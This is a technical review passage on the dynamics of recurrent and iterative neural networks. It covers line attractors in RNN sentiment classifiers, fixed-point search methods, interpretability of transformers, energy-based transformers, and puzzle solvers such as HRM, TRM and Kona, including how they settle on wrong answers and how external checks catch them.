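Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, looked for this structure in networks that label reviews as positive or negative. They trained a plain RNN and three gated ones (the LSTM, the GRU and the Update Gate RNN), which learn when to keep or overwrite parts of their state. They used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

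The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. With the input off, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a single curve. Near these points, a word's effect decays with a time constant of roughly 1,000 words along the slowest direction and about 100 words along each of the next two. The average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so by the end of a review about 84% of the first word's effect remains along the slowest direction, and about 17% along each of the next two.

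Words like "amazing" and "horrible" pushed the state in opposite directions along the curve, and neutral words hardly moved it. The curve also ran in the direction that the output layer reads. In effect, the network keeps a running total of good and bad words. The other architectures and datasets gave similar results, although the plain RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

The linear equations predict the network's next state with an error of about 10% of the state's length. Simply repeating the previous state might also give a small error, because one word often moves the state only a little, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not make this comparison. Errors build up over many words, and the linearised LSTM did much worse than the original at classifying whole reviews, so the extracted equations cannot replace it. However, a linear network trained from scratch was only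 about 3% worse than the LSTM, so adding up evidence is enough for most of the accuracy.

The task helps explain why these networks were readable. A bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and ignores word order, reached 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.8% for the best RNN. On IMDB it beat all four RNNs.

In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to more classes. A network sorting news articles into three topics kept its state inside a rough triangle, with one corner per topic. In general, N separate classes gave a shape with N − 1 dimensions, because the network only has to track how far each class leads the others. Simple word counts from the training data predicted the number of dimensions. Penalising large weights during training could reduce that number, so the shape depends on the training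 method as well as the task.

### Which claims survived an intervention

Most of the 2019 evidence is descriptive, covering the shape of the curve, the eigenvalues, and how words align with both. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also ran the LSTM without input, starting from states it had visited, and its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps, as expected of an attractor. But a running total of word sentiment can't explain how a network handles "not bad".

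*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) addresses that problem. Shuffling the words in each Yelp review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about four percentage points, so word order mattered. Words like "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, to places where the network responds differently to the next few words. The state then drifts back over five to ten words. Two directions accounted for 96% of these pushes. The earlier plots missed them because they showed only the directions in which the state varies most.

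Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then erased the state's component along these directions (this time using three) after every word. "Not" and "extremely" no longer acted as modifiers, individual words had the same effect as before, and accuracy fell about as far as it had with shuffled text. Erasing three random directions made almost no difference. These results are good causal evidence for their account of context.

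They also tried to rebuild the mechanism in a simpler model. They started with a bag-of-words classifier, which had 93.57% accuracy on Yelp, and added modifier effects that fade over a few words and extra weight for words at the beginning and end of a review. These additions raised accuracy to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%.

The line itself has not been tested as strongly. Moving the state along it would change the answer almost by definition, since the output layer reads that direction. One could instead move the state halfway through a review and check whether later words add to the new total. Neither study tried to attack the network by padding a bad review with mild praise. This should work easily if the network keeps a running total, especially if the praise comes at the start, where the GRU gave words extra weight.

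### Missing fixed points

The optimiser finds only the fixed points that its starting states lead to, and the method doesn't show whether it has found them all. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) notes that the choice of starting states can matter a great deal in large networks, and uses 10,000. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six for each of two rhythms, all close to the network's average activity. Six may be enough to find a fixed point near that activity, but the search could miss others elsewhere.

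*A Learning Algorithm for Threshold Boolean Networks with Prescribed Fixed Points* (2026) finds all of a network's fixed points by checking every state, which is feasible because its networks have 13 on–off units and therefore only 8,192 states.

Networks of ReLU units allow a cleverer search, because each on–off pattern of the units leaves only linear equations to solve (Section 8), but the number of patterns is again a problem. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that far fewer patterns can occur if the weight matrix has low rank, that is, if the units influence one another through only a few combined signals. With 100 ReLU units and two such signals, at most 5,051 patterns can occur, which is few enough to solve them all. An approximate search using the same amount of computation generally missed some of the 17 fixed points in a test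 network.

*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) describes a faster search called SCYFI, which jumps from one pattern to another and can get stuck repeating the same sequence of patterns. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) adapts SCYFI to continuous-time networks.

One can also avoid the search by choosing the dynamics before training. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) trained low-rank networks of 64 to 1,024 units to follow equations they had written down, including some with several attractors. This approach requires knowing in advance which equations would solve the task.

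### A map drawn with the input off

All the fixed points in the text studies are for an input of zero. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results with the average word as a constant input, but real words differ from the average, and each one changes the update. Khona and Fiete say attractor analysis needs "effectively autonomous" dynamics, with inputs that stay constant and do not favour some attractors over others. The words of a review meet neither condition. The zero-input analysis describes where the state drifts between informative words, but an attacker who chooses every word can leave it no time to drift.

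When the input is held constant, one can map a network's fixed points separately for each input value. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. They searched for fixed points at 51 input values and found a different unstable one for each, in the middle of the oscillation. The eigenvalues at each fixed point accurately predicted the wave's frequency, even though the network's state never came near that point.

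Linear equations, though, usually hold only near the point where one derives them. Sussillo and Barak dealt with this by switching at every moment to the equations of the nearest slow point. For a network that averaged its last two inputs, this method closely reproduced how the network stored a new input (mean squared error 0.007) and less accurately reproduced how it shifted an old one (0.074). *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) fits nonlinear equations on curved surfaces that pass through the fixed points.

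### Fine tuning and slow drift

A line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which no training method will achieve. Khona and Fiete explain that the network's feedback must precisely cancel the natural decay of its activity. This fine-tuning problem seems to make line attractors useless for explaining any real network.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, argue that it doesn't. Their smallest example has two units that inhibit each other. Adding a variable weight w gives

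dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ReLU(1 − wx₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + ReLU(1 − wx₁)

At w = 1, every state on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 with neither value negative is a fixed point, and the network can store a number as the difference x₁ − x₂. While both units are active, that difference changes at a rate of w − 1 times itself. At w = 0.99, only the midpoint of that line is still a fixed point. At w = 1.01, the midpoint is unstable and the state drifts to one of the two ends. In both cases, the state still falls quickly onto a line and then moves along it very slowly. At w = 0.99, the stored difference loses 63% in 100 units of time but only about 10% in 10, so a network that needs its memory for 10 units loses little of it.

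Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem about such systems to show that this holds generally. If a continuous attractor has finite extent and pulls nearby states in strongly enough, a small change to the equations leaves a surface of the same shape, along which the state drifts slowly. The average memory error after time t is then at most t times the fastest drift speed on that surface.

In one study, RNNs of several types learned to remember an angle, and every solution had a slow ring. The number of fixed points on the ring varied. This hardly affected accuracy over the 256 steps used in training, but it greatly affected accuracy over longer periods. A ring with four evenly spaced attractors eventually moves every stored angle to the nearest of the four, an error of up to 45°. With twelve, the error is at most 15°. This is perhaps the best argument for inspecting fixed points, because networks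 that perform alike in ordinary tests can differ in ways that only a much longer test would reveal.

Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, also found alternating attractors and saddles in GRUs and LSTMs, but they judge the pattern more harshly and describe it as shattering the continuous memory. In their own network, a second group of units divides the activity of the first. On a task that only required holding an angle, this network's state drifted extremely slowly along its ring, while their GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn the task.

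Opinions also differ on how much trained networks have in common. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, reports that networks trained on the same task end up with very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. The networks that Ságodi and colleagues trained to store an angle are an exception. The task may explain the difference, since a three-bit memory needs eight stable states, while storing an angle doesn't require a particular number. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) points out that two systems can have the same number of fixed points in different places, so it also checks their positions.

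### Tools for transformers

An ordinary transformer or feedforward network applies a different function in each layer, so it has no single update whose fixed points researchers could look for. They look instead for parts of its activity that people can interpret. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic or type of word.

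Such dictionaries also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Llama 3 8B. Two runs that differed only in their random starting weights shared about 30% of their features. In *AxBench* (2025), simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts in language models and steering the models' output.

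Circuit tracing is a method for explaining a single output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replace parts of a transformer with a more readable substitute and draw a graph of which features led to which. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Swapping the Texas features for California ones inside the original model changed the answer to Sacramento.

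This is the same kind of check as erasing the directions for "not", on a much larger network. But the graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they don't explain the model's attention patterns. Like the linearised LSTM, the substitute is also an imperfect copy. The substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time.

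Where fixed-point analysis works, it explains a network more completely than a circuit graph does, because one map covers every review the network might process, while a circuit graph covers one prompt. However, the networks it has explained this well have at most about a thousand units, and their tasks require storing only a few quantities, whereas a large language model has to store many more. Nobody has shown that adding recurrent connections to a model of that size would make it as easy to interpret as the sentiment networks.

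### Looped and large language models

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers many times, so it has a single update to study. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. The input text stays the same throughout the loop, and the state starts at random. They plotted how the state for each word moved as the loop ran. Many states settled at a fixed point, some orbited, and others kept drifting in one direction. Different random starts led to the same kind of behaviour for a given word.

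A search for fixed points alone would miss the orbits and the drifts. The size of the state is another obstacle. The model has about 5,000 state values per word, so a 1,000-word text has five million, and the full matrix J would have 25 trillion entries. One can still estimate its largest eigenvalues without writing it out, but one cannot inspect every direction as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tried to read the same model's intermediate states as words and found little evidence of readable reasoning steps.

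Dynamical analysis can also treat a whole language model as the update and its text as the state. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had models paraphrase a passage, then repeatedly paraphrase their own output. The text usually ended up alternating between two versions. These attractors are readable sentences, but they don't show how the model computes them internally.

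## Iterative solvers for puzzles and language

The state of the looped language model in Section 9 settled for some words and kept changing for others. Since 2025, several groups have built models meant to settle on the answer itself, for text and for puzzles such as Sudoku. Puzzles make it easy to measure how often a network settles on a wrong answer, because anyone can check the answer against the rules.

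### A transformer that scores predictions

An ordinary language model reads some text and, in one pass, gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, proposed a model that takes the text x and a candidate prediction ŷ together and returns one number, the energy E(x, ŷ). The prediction starts as random noise, and gradient steps improve it:

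ŷ ← ŷ − α∇E(x, ŷ)

Here ∇E is the gradient with respect to ŷ, and α is the step size. The text stays clamped, and the noise only sets the starting state. Training runs the descent, compares the final ŷ with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights so that the descent ends closer to that token. It never specifies what energy a prediction should have.

The model can spend more computation on a token by taking more steps, or by running several descents from different noise and keeping the result with the lowest energy. Gladstone and colleagues call the second method self-verification, although the same network produces and scores the candidates.

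Training used only two or three steps of energy descent per prediction because longer descents made it unstable. The models' energy soon levelled off for predictable words but did not converge for harder ones such as "fox".

They also do badly when there are many right answers. Training shapes the energy into a bowl around each correct answer. If half the correct answers are at −1 and half at +1, a single bowl fitted to both has its lowest point at 0, which is wrong. When Gladstone and colleagues trained a version to generate images from captions, the images were often blurred.

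### Steeper curves from a worse start

Gladstone and colleagues trained energy-based models with up to 800 million parameters and compared them with standard modern feedforward transformers. As the amount of training text grew, energy-based models with about 49 million parameters improved up to 35% faster than the transformers. When the researchers scaled up model size or total computation instead, the energy-based models improved only slightly faster.

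Training with two steps took 6.66 times as much computation as training a comparable feedforward transformer. Whether a steeper slope can make up for this depends heavily on how much steeper it is. Suppose that both models' errors fall as a power of computation, and that they start level after training on the same text, with the energy-based model having used 6.66 times the computation. If its slope is r times as steep, the two are level at equal computation once the budget reaches

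6.66^(r/(r−1))

times what the feedforward model started with. For r = 1.35 this is about 1,500. For r = 1.05 it is about 10¹⁷, far more than anyone could spend. The prediction that energy-based transformers will win at large scale therefore rests on a small difference between slopes that nobody has measured at that scale. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

The results on unfamiliar text are more encouraging. The table shows perplexity, for which lower values are better. A perplexity of 30 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

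| Text | Feedforward transformer | Energy-based transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| Reading questions (SQuAD) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary maths questions (BIG-bench) | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Matching brackets (BIG-bench) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The energy-based model was slightly worse on the kind of text it had trained on, yet better on three of the four unfamiliar sets. Extra steps and a choice among candidates improved perplexity by up to 29%, with larger gains on less familiar text. The feedforward transformer could not gain in this way because it has no means of spending more computation on a single token. Larger language models can do so indirectly by writing out intermediate steps, but these models were too small to benefit from that. (The paper's text and its list of settings disagree on whether they had 6 or 49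 million parameters.)

Early in training, choosing the lowest-energy prediction from ten candidates sometimes gave worse results than choosing from two. Gladstone and colleagues think the search had found bad predictions with low energy. Gradient descent on ŷ can exploit mistakes in the energy score much as PGD exploits a classifier's mistakes, and a longer search has more chances to find one. The problem shrank with more training data, and the gain from choosing among five candidates rose from 4–8% to 10–14% on the brackets test.

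### Reaching the same answer from any start

Running a model for longer may not help if its answer depends on the noise it starts from. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a network path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same behaviour from every starting state. The update z ← (z + 1)/2 is path independent because it always converges to 1, but the update z ← z + 1 and Hopfield memories are not.

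To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues ran a network on several inputs until it settled, swapped the settled states between the inputs, and ran it again from those states until it settled. The score is the average cosine similarity between the first and second results, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They trained networks to find paths through 9 × 9 mazes and to compute the running parities of 32-bit strings (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even). They then tested the networks on larger problems and searched for the most damaging starting state, with no limit on its size.

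| Network and task | Path independence score | Accuracy | Accuracy from the worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependent, 13 × 13 mazes | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| Path independent, 13 × 13 mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Path dependent, 64 bits | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |
| Path independent, 64 bits | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the basin argument working as intended, because the attacker controls only the starting state and not the maze.

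Across many networks, those with higher scores were also more accurate when run for much longer than in training. Anil and colleagues also changed the property directly by retraining twelve of the parity networks. Starting half the training examples from random noise raised both the score and the accuracy, as did varying the number of iterations. Penalising agreement between different starts lowered both. This is fairly good evidence that the property improves accuracy, though random starts may also help training in other ways.

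A network can end in the same behaviour without settling into a fixed state. One maze network ended up cycling through states, and the cycle differed between two solvers, but the network solved more than 99.9% of mazes with either solver.

Both tasks can be solved by simple procedures that never need a guess, unlike the hardest Sudokus. Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR), a 2026 model, is trained from random starting states to encourage path independence on harder puzzles. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested EqR themselves in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*. It solved 98.8% of very hard Sudokus but only 17% of puzzles in Tapa, which involves shading cells in a grid. A simpler network trained on the same Tapa puzzles solved 73%, so random starts are evidently not enough on every puzzle.

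### A solver that fails on easy puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM; Wang et al., 2025) repeatedly applies the same block of layers to a hidden state while the puzzle input stays fixed. Trained on 1,000 Sudokus and altered copies of them, it solved 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a test set of 422,786 very hard puzzles. Language models of early 2025, such as o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, solved none of them.

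HRM's training method assumes that a solved puzzle is a fixed point. To save computation, it replaces the matrix (I − J)⁻¹ from Section 7 with the identity matrix I. This is a good approximation only at a fixed point where J is small. Along a direction with λ = 0.9, the correct factor is 10 and the shortcut uses 1.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the assumption. On the hard test puzzles, HRM kept the solution once it found it. They then blanked out only one row or one cell of completed grids. HRM held a correct answer on about 75% of these easy puzzles. On others it found the solution within a few updates and then drifted away from it, and on a few it never filled in a single missing digit correctly. It can also overwrite the printed clues, because nothing in its design forces it to keep them.

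They trace this to the training set, which lacked nearly finished puzzles from which HRM could learn to leave a correct grid unchanged. Adding copies of the training puzzles with some blanks already filled in stopped the drift and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme to 59.9%.

*Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) also found that the training puzzles determine whether a model keeps the answer it settles on. A model trained on Sudokus with a single solution kept its answer for 500 more steps in 99% of runs. A model trained on puzzles with many solutions left its settled answer in 89% of runs, even when the test puzzle had only one solution.

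### Wrong answers that stay put

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly with each update. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise describes gradual refinement on Sudoku, but on mazes it describes one large correction followed by small adjustments. An average can hide sudden jumps, however. Ren and Liu found that on single Sudokus the error usually stayed level for many updates and then dropped to zero almost at once, or never dropped.

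In some failed runs, the state settled at a fixed point with a wrong answer. In some runs that eventually succeeded, it lingered near a wrong fixed point before jumping to the right one. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped a plane through both points and found a clear border, where starting states on each side moved towards the nearer point. These false attractors resemble the mixtures in a Hopfield network (Section 2), but nobody can list them in advance.

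Ren and Liu investigated what holds false attractors in place by counting the repeated digits in every row, column and box of the network's current answer. One false attractor sat in a shallow local minimum of this count, so moving towards the correct answer slightly increased the count before reducing it to zero. They do not conclude that HRM minimises the count. The count would be an incomplete energy because it is zero for any legal grid, including one that ignores the clues. Shi and colleagues show a network that settled on such a grid, with every row, column and box correct but one of the printed clues changed.

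Shi and colleagues mostly studied the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor to HRM. They examined the 4,320 Sudokus that one trained TRM still failed after many extra updates. In 239 of them the state had practically stopped moving, and in 4,073 it was still moving irregularly. Wrong fixed points therefore accounted for under 6% of these failures.

The 239 stationary states were robust to noise. Shi and colleagues added random noise at seven strengths, up to the size of the state, with 16 trials per puzzle at each strength. After 64 more updates, all 26,768 trials gave the same wrong answer, and none had passed through a correct one. These states would therefore get a perfect score on a robustness test that checked only whether the output survived a disturbance. The hidden state returned to its old neighbourhood in 75% of trials with the weakest noise and 7% with the strongest,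 so the wrong answer occupied a region much larger than a single point.

Shi and colleagues found the opposite combination, with correct answers in states that cycled or kept moving irregularly. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) tracked two versions of TRM after they had reached the answer. Movement dropped sharply, but a small push in the most sensitive direction still grew at first. Only the version with attention absorbed the push within 16 steps.

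These results limit what one can infer from convergence. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes a model that stops computing when its state stops changing. This saves time, but the model would stop at a stable wrong answer too. Hakimi (2026), in *Form Follows Function*, suggests treating failure to settle as a warning and using a separate program to check stable answers against the rules. The warning would catch most of the 4,320 failures but also flag some correct answers. Only the separate program would catch the remaining 239 failures.

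### Changing the puzzle to move the attractor

The simplest remedy for a wrong answer is to run the solver for more steps. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* ran TRM for 512 steps instead of 16, which raised the share of puzzles it solved at some point from 59% to 88% with attention and from 74% to 92% without. But a few of Shi and colleagues' puzzles remained unsolved after 2.9 million steps. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) instead addresses the problem during training, with a method called fixed-point forcing that aims to make correct solutions attract nearby states.

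Ren and Liu gave HRM several attempts at each puzzle. Renaming the digits, for instance turning every 1 into a 7, produces an equivalent puzzle but a different clamped input. A majority vote over nine renamed versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. A vote over ten snapshots of the network from the same training run gave 64.2%. Combining both methods with training on the nearly finished puzzles gave 96.9%, but required running the network roughly 100 times per puzzle.

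Shi and colleagues instead write a guess into the puzzle. Their method finds an empty cell where TRM's prediction is uncertain, fills in a digit other than TRM's current top prediction, and restarts from the original state. Because the puzzle stays clamped, the guess changes every later update and can remove the wrong attractor, as changing the input does in the tanh unit from Section 1. They proved with computer assistance that, in networks trained on 4 × 4 Sudokus, changing the input can make a wrong attractor meet an unstable fixed point and vanish. They have numerical evidence of the same process for full-size puzzles.

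The next table compares the methods on three puzzles, in per cent. "Own" means the network selected its final answer by its own confidence or by a vote. "Check" means a program could select any candidate that obeyed the rules.

| Method | Sudoku, own | Sudoku, check | Maze, own | Maze, check | Tapa, own | Tapa, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, up to 16 steps | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
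| TRM, 6,400 steps | 98.1 | 98.2 | 85.1 | 91.6 | 67.7 | 75.4 |
| EqR | 98.8 | 98.8 | 87.4 | 95.0 | 17.4 | 26.7 |
| Attractor Models | 94.8 | 94.8 | 53.6 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 82.2 |
| TRM with guesses and equivalent puzzles | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 95.9 |

The maze columns show most clearly why a network's own confidence score can't replace checking its answers. With 6,400 steps, TRM solved no more mazes than before, and selecting answers by confidence lowered its accuracy by more than six points, because it gave higher confidence to a wrong answer than to a right one it had already found. This hardly ever happened on Sudoku, so a confidence score that works on one puzzle may fail on another.

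The Attractor Models row also shows how much results can vary between laboratories. *Solve the Loop* (2026), which introduced these models, reports 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% on the same maze collection. Shi and colleagues got a higher Sudoku score on a subset of 3,072 puzzles, but a much lower maze score. They also had to fix an error in the released solver that had made training break down in their runs.

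### An energy made of the rules

In a network that learns its energy or its update from examples, a wrong answer can be stable because stability isn't defined by the puzzle's rules. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) builds the rules in as explicit constraints. Its network has one unit for each digit in each cell, and it finds the constraints by counting which combinations never occur in 1,000 solved Sudoku grids. This gives 7,290 prohibitions, which is correct because Sudoku has 810 pairs of cells that may not share a digit, and there are nine digits.

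By a rough calculation, 1,000 grids are about enough. Any two cells that no rule connects both contain a given digit in at least 1.2% of random grids. There are many thousands of such combinations of two cells and a digit, and on average only about 0.05 of them would fail to appear in 1,000 grids.

According to the paper's theorems, the network stops exactly at states that obey the constraints, so any answer it stops at is correct. It solved all but 27 of the 422,786 test puzzles within its time limit, and solved those 27 when it ran for longer. Its knowledge is also easy to read and extend. After a separate count of the rule for diagonals, the network solved all 200 puzzles of a variant called X-Sudoku without training on any.

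This works because the rules of Sudoku are simple prohibitions that counting can recover. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for a good paragraph or a correct diagnosis, so energy-based language models have to learn their energy function, which may be wrong.

### Kona's energy and Aleph's proofs

Logical Intelligence announced Kona 1.0, a commercial energy-based model, in January 2026. Its product page, *Kona 1.0*, advertises "Certainty, Not Probability" and says the model "replaces trust with proof". The company's technical description, *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), is more modest. Kona learns an energy for complete and partial solutions, works in a continuous hidden space, and uses approximate gradients to repair the parts that seem wrong. The energy is therefore an estimate, like that of an energy-based transformer.

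The main public evidence is a Sudoku demonstration. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that in about a week Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles, averaging 313 milliseconds each. A group of language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, solved 2% overall, with GPT-5.2 doing best at 6.9%. Solving nearly 13,000 puzzles with Kona cost about $4 in computing, compared with about $11,000 for the language models' attempts.

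The company had switched off code execution for every model so that the test would measure reasoning rather than coding, since a language model could otherwise write and run a short search program. This is a fair choice for comparing architectures, but in ordinary use a language model that can run code doesn't have to solve the puzzle token by token. The comparison is also not purely between architectures, because Kona had learned the structure of Sudoku beforehand, though the company says not from solved puzzles, while the language models had no special training.

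Logical Intelligence calls the language models' failure an inherent limitation that more computation cannot fix. Later results on similar puzzles count against this. In October 2026 Shi and colleagues gave language models 60 puzzles of four kinds, including Tapa but not Sudoku, with up to 128,000 tokens per answer. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 33% at medium reasoning effort and 78% at the highest setting, and Claude Opus 5 solved 75%. TRM networks trained separately for each kind of puzzle, with guesses and equivalent puzzles, averaged 92%. Small specialised solvers therefore still led, but by much less than in the Kona demonstration.

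To judge whether Kona's energy can verify its answers, readers would need to know how often it assigns low energy to a wrong grid. Kona failed on 3.8% of the puzzles, and the company does not report whether those failures had high energy. A program can check any one grid explicitly, confirming in well under a millisecond that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the clues are unchanged. Such a check is as reliable as its list of rules, whatever produced the answer.

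A machine-checked proof can show, for example, that a piece of software meets its specification for every possible input, with a small trusted program checking each step of the argument. Logical Intelligence has a separate system for this, Aleph, which coordinates language models, Kona and other tools. The company's launch announcement described Aleph as already available for formal verification and for generating code with machine-checkable proofs, while Kona was about to enter pilot programmes. Aleph has also achieved what the company calls a near-perfect score on PutnamBench, a collection of hard mathematics problems that require formal proofs.

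A proof that passes the checker is valid whether Kona, a language model or a person suggested it. Aleph's results are therefore evidence for the whole system and its checker, but they do not show that low energy in Kona implies correctness. A learned energy may still help find a proof sooner. It would only need to be right often enough to save time, because the checker would reject its mistakes.

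### What limits the size of settling models

A puzzle solver settles once per puzzle, but an energy-based language model must minimize its energy again for every token. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so three steps take roughly six to nine times as much computation as one pass through an ordinary transformer of the same size. Choosing the best of five candidates multiplies that by five. Gladstone and colleagues accept that the extra computation would not be worthwhile where a quick answer is good enough.

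When removing noise from images, their model used three passes, while a diffusion transformer, which is also iterative, used 300. Their model also did better on images noisier than those in training, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 23.3 decibels compared with the transformer's 19.6.

Training can also shorten the settling. The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* start from an ordinary network's proposal and solve for a fixed point in about 8 to 16 iterations. As training continues, the proposal gets closer to the fixed point, so the solver needs fewer iterations. Like the distillation experiment in Section 4, this suggests that a feedforward network could replace much of the iteration.

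The largest energy-based transformers have 800 million parameters. Gladstone and colleagues' biggest experiment took about 1,300 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. In 2025 they estimated that the leading models were roughly 1,000 times the size of theirs and trained on 1,000 times as much data. The compute required and unstable training both make it hard to scale up, and a badly chosen step size often made training fail. The looped language model in Section 9 is larger, at 3.5 billion parameters, but does not always settle.
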